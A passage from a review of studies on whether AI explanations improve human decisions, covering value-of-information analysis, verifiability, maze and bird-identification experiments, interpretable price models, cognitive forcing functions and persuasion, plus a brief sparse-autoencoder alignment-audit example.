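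People with the confidence baseline were already right on 89% of the beer reviews, so even a perfect explanation could have added only 11 percentage points. Guo and colleagues estimate that the actual explanations could add almost nothing to people's decisions, except for Explain-Top-1 on book reviews, which by itself supplied about half the theoretical value. Most of the sentiment highlights, like the invented explanation about outside topics, seem to have pointed people to evidence they were already using.

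The one-point gain from Explain-Top-1 on books fits the exception but is weak evidence for it, because adaptive explanations had the same measured gain and contained little that was new. On beer reviews, the interval for Explain-Top-2 lies entirely below zero, so highlighting both sides probably did slight harm. But this is only one of eight comparisons, and it rests on a single set of 50 reviews.

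Guo and colleagues say that the analysis, done beforehand, would have predicted the disappointing sentiment results. They recommend collecting decisions from a small group without explanations, then choosing the explanation that adds most to those decisions. This would cost little and could prevent a large experiment that could not succeed. But they did the analysis after the results were known, and two studies are too few to establish how well it predicts.

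### Five explanations in an alignment audit

Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to an alignment audit, in which an investigator looks for harmful effects of a model's training. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, one of the two models, picked at random, wrote a continuation. The task was to decide which model had written it.

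The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which responds to a recurring pattern in the text. Qwen3-14B, an open language model, wrote a short description of each feature. Five displays, which Guo and colleagues call SAE-top-1 to SAE-top-5, showed the descriptions of the one to five most important features. The number in each name is the number of features shown, not the number of answers.

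No people took part in this test. Qwen3-14B also made the decisions, both with and without the feature descriptions:

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| 2 | 0 (−1 to 7) |
| 3 | 2 (1 to 3) |
| 4 | 3 (2 to 4) |
| 5 | 4 (3 to 5) |

(The upper limit of 7 for two features is out of line with the others and may be a misprint.)

For the ideal decision-maker, the value of the explanations rose until they showed three features, then levelled off. Those three features alone supplied about 96% of the theoretical value, so the ideal decision-maker hardly needed the text. Each of the five displays also contained more than half of the information missing from Qwen's unaided decisions. But Qwen's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features, and it kept rising with the fourth and fifth.

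Information that is redundant for an ideal reader can thus still help an imperfect one, perhaps because the extra features repeated the same evidence in a form easier to recognise. Even with five features, Qwen still performed well below the ideal reader. Guo and colleagues suggest training users to extract more from the explanations.

Human auditors might not respond in the same way. A language model reads all five descriptions, but a person may lose patience and skim them or stop after two. Qwen had also written the descriptions itself, which could have made them easier for it to use. In addition, only the instructions for the version with features described Qwen as a security analyst. That difference probably did not cause the gain, since the display with one feature used the same instructions and had no effect.

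### Clusters, small samples and the choice of score

Calculating R(X) requires knowing how often each kind of review is deceptive, but no two reviews are identical. If every review counts as its own kind, the calculation only looks up each review's known answer, and the ideal score is 100%.

Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar texts into clusters. They use half the data to estimate how common each answer is within a cluster, then check the resulting score on the other half. They reject any grouping whose score drops by a percentage point or more, and take the ideal score from the highest-scoring grouping that remains.

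People could exceed the limit this produces, because they read the whole review and may notice something that the clustering discards, while the ideal decision-maker knows only which cluster the review belongs to. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the limit holds only if participants see the clustered version instead of the full review. The participants in the studies by Lai and Tan and by Bansal and colleagues saw the full reviews.

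Small samples can push the estimate in the other direction. Each sentiment task had only 50 reviews, and the search started at ten clusters, so a cluster held at most five reviews on average. Many people judged each review. If judgments of the same review ended up in both halves of the data, the check could not detect memorising.

The ideal score for the hotel reviews may be too high. If 10 points are a fifth of the theoretical value, that value is about 50 points, and the ideal reader is right almost 100% of the time. Lai and Tan's classifier was right on 87% of these reviews. The calculation is rough because the figures are rounded, and a reader could certainly be more accurate than the classifier. But if the ideal score is too high, the published percentages understate how much of the achievable gain came from the heatmap and the similar reviews.

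The values also depend on how the researchers score decisions. Both reanalyses count right answers, so information has value only if it changes somebody's answer. Suppose people are right on 89% of reviews, and an explanation shows that they are right on 97% of one half and 81% of the other. The best policy is still to keep their answer every time, so the explanation does not improve accuracy.

Now suppose that people can also pass a review to a colleague who is right 85% of the time. Without the explanation they should keep every review, since 89% is better than 85%. With it, they should pass on the doubtful half, and accuracy becomes

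0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 85% = 91%

The same explanation is now worth 2 points.

Guo and colleagues propose handling such uncertainty by repeating the calculation for different thresholds. A threshold is the probability at which a person switches from one action to the other. A doctor may want a biopsy at a 10% chance of disease, while someone who counts both kinds of error equally switches at 50%. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable for any decision about the same two possible answers.

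They also suggest using the lowest value across all thresholds as a cautious estimate. But over the full range that value falls to zero, because hardly any evidence would change the decision at a threshold close to 0% or 100%. Someone therefore still has to choose which thresholds are realistic.

For the sentiment displays, a human-complementary value near zero therefore means that the highlights gave little reason to change people's answers. The highlights might still have shown which answers were doubtful, which could help a system that can send those cases to a second reader. But the AI's confidence was already on the screen and might have served the same purpose.

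## Why more explanation sometimes helps: checking, effort and persuasion

An ideal reader learns nothing new from an explanation computed from the case. If the explanation helps real people, it must do so by changing how they use the information they already have. It may let them check the AI's answer, or make checking easy enough to be worth the effort. Extra detail can also distract people from the case, or make them more willing to accept whatever the AI recommends.

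These accounts predict different results. If explanations help people check the AI, they should raise accuracy when the AI is wrong without lowering it when the AI is right. If explanations persuade people, they should increase agreement with the AI in both cases. If effort matters, the same explanation should work better when the task is harder, and people should check more when a right answer pays more.

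### Checking an answer against its explanation

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI predicts whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check the prediction. If the AI highlights a route, they only have to check that it doesn't cross a wall.

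Fok and Weld compare this with the NP-complete problems of computer science, where a solution may take exponentially long to find but is quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

Even in the maze, checking the highlighted route can prove that a route exists, but not that none does. If the highlighted route crosses a wall, the AI's reason is bad, but another route may still exist. If the AI predicts that there is no route, it has nothing to highlight.

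Suppose that people can recognise every right answer and solve the other cases themselves. If the AI's accuracy is a and theirs is h, then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI labels only 10% of images correctly. A person who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and a person who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. Even a poor AI does no harm if people can check its answers perfectly. (The formula assumes that people are as accurate on the AI's errors as on other cases.)

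Few explanations give the reader enough to check the answer. A highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm where he was born, provided the source is reliable. A highlighted sentence praising a film's special effects looks the same on the page, but it doesn't show whether the review is positive, because the rest of the review may be scathing.

Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. A route to one exit gives little information about the other two. They expect people to benefit only if the display shows the shortest route to every exit, though they did not test this. Explain-Top-2 does something similar for reviews, but less completely, because a highlighted phrase is only a sample of the evidence for its answer, while a shortest route is all the evidence needed about its exit.

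An explanation can also help by exposing bad reasoning, such as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this will seldom improve decisions. An AI often gives a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and it can also give a bad reason for a right one. Someone who notices the bad reason may reject the right answer, and even if they don't reject it, they still have to solve the problem from scratch.

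To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. All 29 tasks fit their argument, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, which leaves room for judgment about which explanations qualify.

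### Similar photographs and heatmaps

People's ability to check an answer also depends on what they know. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special training to judge whether an AI had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include many everyday objects, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

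Everyone saw the AI's label and confidence, and before each question they saw a short definition and three random examples of the category. Some groups also saw a heatmap. GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps marked the areas that mattered most for the AI's label, while a third kind marked the main object without using the AI. The last group saw the three nearest neighbours of the photograph being judged, which are the training photographs from the named category most similar to it.

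| Display | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs were significantly more accurate than those shown GradCAM or the heatmap of the main object (p < 0.035). They were also 3.6 points more accurate than the group shown only the label and confidence, but that difference was about the same as the margin of error.

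Similar images can help people notice when an AI's label is wrong. In one case, the AI had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the three lorikeets shown beside it for comparison had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A heatmap would highlight the bird whether the label was right or wrong. Researchers often rate heatmaps by how well they pick out the object, but these ratings correlated at most weakly with people's accuracy (0.22).

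In the dog-breed task, people shown similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people shown only the AI's label and confidence (p < 0.024). The AI's mistakes often involved two breeds that look almost identical to a layperson, such as the Bernese mountain dog and the Gordon setter. An expert could have used the photographs to check the label, but to these participants the three dogs in the photographs mostly looked like a match.

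The dog result also depends on how often the AI was wrong. About two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photographs slightly to fool the AI. Rejecting every label would have given about 67% accuracy, higher than any group achieved on dogs. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen counted only unaltered photographs and weighted them by how often each kind occurs, people shown similar photographs had the highest accuracy on dogs, 82.9%. Accepting every label with a confidence of at least 50% would have given 81.1%.

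Persuasion could explain this reversal. People who saw explanations tended to accept labels more often, except with the heatmap of the main object. Accepting more labels lowers accuracy when most are wrong and raises it when most are right. But persuasion cannot explain the ImageNet result. Showing people similar photographs raised accuracy by about 4 points on unaltered photographs and also on altered ones, where every label was wrong. People who were only more willing to accept labels would have done worse on the altered photographs.

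### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking the answer or solving the problem themselves against the benefit of being right more often. If the effort doesn't seem worth it, they accept the AI's answer, including when it is wrong.

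If an AI is wrong on one case in five and each right answer pays 50 cents, checking every answer can earn at most 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents more per case than accepting them all. If a right answer pays 1 cent, checking can earn at most 0.2 cents more per case, and few people would trace a long route through a maze for that amount.

In this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. It helps little when people can quickly do the task themselves, or when following the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues' results reflect both problems, because judging sentiment was too easy and the arguments about the law-school questions were too hard to follow.

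Five experiments with 731 people in total tested the account. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options, with a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The mazes measured 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). One explanation highlighted the AI's route on the maze, and another gave the same route as a written list, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

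| Comparison | Mazes | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of prediction only | Easy and medium | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route instead of prediction only | Hard | Lower |
| Written route instead of prediction only | All | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route instead of written route | Medium and hard | Lower |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | Lower |

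The written route contains the same information as the highlighted one, so in principle it allows the same check. But it was no better than showing the prediction alone, presumably because people had to match each word to a square. The bonus changed people's behaviour without changing the display. Together, these results show that the effort and reward of checking matter, as well as whether a check is possible.

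The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker. On the statistical model's scale, the estimated benefit of the highlighted route was 1.74 for hard mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.16 for easy ones (−1.68 to 2.17), so the benefit could be as large on easy mazes as on hard ones. The benefit on hard mazes is better supported because it appeared again in the bonus experiment. The route also raised accuracy on hard mazes in an analysis that Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned.

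They also tried to make the AI's mistakes impossible to miss by colouring the rest of the route blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this display, and each of them saw about three wrong recommendations. The program has to detect the illegal move to colour the route this way, and a real system that could do so would not need to recommend that exit.

In the last experiment, 76 people repeatedly chose between a maze that came with only a prediction and one that came with an explanation but paid less. On medium mazes, they valued the highlighted route about 19 credits (roughly 2 cents) more than the written one. This supports the idea that people care about the effort an explanation saves them.

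More recent results are mixed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations added no significant benefit on very hard visual puzzles but helped a great deal on law-school questions. The cost-benefit account fits both results if the explanations were hard to match to the puzzles but made it easy to compare the four answers to a law question. It would fit the opposite results just as easily, unless researchers measure how much work the checking takes before they see the effect on accuracy.

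### Seeing inside the model

Showing how a model works gives people more to check, but also more to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 people to predict New York apartment prices. Most had help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some of them could see the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

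The visible two-feature model added $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw this model were the best at guessing what it would predict (p < 0.001). But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people given the hidden eight-feature model did (p = 0.5), although following them exactly would have made people more accurate.

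The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the model's prediction, which was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The result was the same in an experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high (p < 0.001).

This is surprising, because the weights show exactly where the model goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the large weight on bathrooms to find apartments that would mislead the model. They suggest the numbers overloaded participants, who then overlooked how unusual the apartments were.

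They tested this with another 800 people, some of whom saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, as before, people who saw the model's weights corrected it less than people who didn't, both for this apartment and for a smaller one with three bathrooms (p < 0.001 for each). With the message, the difference disappeared for the original apartment (p = 0.996). For the smaller one, it was no longer significant (p = 0.10) but may not have disappeared entirely.

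Information overload is probably only part of the explanation, because two weights are not much to read and the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake. The weights may also have drawn attention to the model's arithmetic and away from the apartment. In unplanned analyses of the first two experiments, however, people who saw eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments.

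A general increase in the model's persuasiveness doesn't explain the results well either. If seeing the weights had made the model more convincing overall, people should also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, but they did not.

When 1,000 new participants estimated every price before learning about the model, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference for the apartment with three bathrooms (p = 0.85). People who have already thought about an apartment are more likely to have noticed its odd layout. In the first two experiments, participants instead began by guessing the model's prediction, which may have anchored those who knew the weights to a high price. This guessing cannot fully explain the harm, because the harm also appeared in the experiment with the red message, where nobody guessed the prediction.

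### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also require people to think about a case before they accept the AI's answer. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where they include checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of them in an experiment with photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer.

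The simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. The ordinary displays showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. In the other displays, people had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. The explanation was the same in every display. The table shows how often the 199 people in the analysis found the right ingredient.

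| | No AI | Ordinary displays | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing functions more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong and reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003), but they did not significantly change overall accuracy. The accuracy formula implies that, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time with the ordinary displays and about 67% with the forcing functions. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the forcing functions would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

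When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function still did much worse than people who had no AI. If those who decided first were initially as accurate as the group without AI, many of them must have given up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or asking.

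The result also doesn't show that people examined the explanation more carefully, since they may just have trusted their own answers more. A group that decided first and then saw a suggestion without an explanation would help distinguish these possibilities.

People rated the system as more complex with the forcing functions (2.95 on a five-point scale) than with the ordinary displays (2.64). Average trust was slightly but not significantly lower. But among people who enjoy effortful thinking, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 (p = 0.02), and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44 (p = 0.03).

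The same people benefited most from the forcing functions. When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions raised the share of meals for which these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% (p = 0.002). For the other half of the participants, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. A designer who chose the display these users said they preferred would probably pick the one that led them to accept more wrong answers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off and warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance or trust.

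### Persuasion and explanations that match a wrong answer

An explanation can persuade people who don't check it, because any added detail may make a recommendation look better supported. The random heatmap on hotel reviews increased agreement although it contained no information about the AI, and Explain-Top-1 on beer reviews made decisions more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But more detail does not always persuade. The written routes through the mazes did not increase over-reliance compared with the prediction alone, and GPT-4o's most extreme rhetoric increased agreement less than its neutral explanations did.

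Researchers can separate persuasion from checking by varying whether the explanation fits the AI's answer. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) did this in *Imperfections of XAI* with 136 people, who each identified 12 birds. Participants first answered alone and then saw the AI's answer with either three example photographs or a written description. The AI identified half the birds correctly. For half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, the explanation did not fit the species the AI had named.

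Example photographs that fit the AI's wrong answer led bird experts to abandon right answers more often. When the 42 experts who saw photographs were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 29% of the time if the photographs fit the AI's answer and 57% of the time if they did not (p < 0.001). Written descriptions did not have this effect.

Across all participants, explanations that fitted the AI's answer also made people more likely to replace their own wrong answer with the AI's right one (p < 0.001). Persuasion would produce this pattern of more agreement in both situations. But people were clearly responding to the explanation's content. Many of the ill-fitting sets mixed several species, which an expert could recognise as a sign that something was wrong.

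Sometimes the ill-fitting photographs revealed the right answer. The AI identified one Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but all three example photographs showed Tennessee warblers. For a Nashville warbler, the AI was right but the examples showed three other species. Fok and Weld describe this problem, in which a bad reason leads people to reject a right answer.

Experts working with the AI were more accurate than experts alone or the AI alone, whether or not the explanations fitted. Spitzer and colleagues cannot attribute this gain to the explanations because no group saw only the AI's answer. Such a group would also show whether well-fitting photographs make people more likely to accept a wrong answer or ill-fitting ones make them less likely to.
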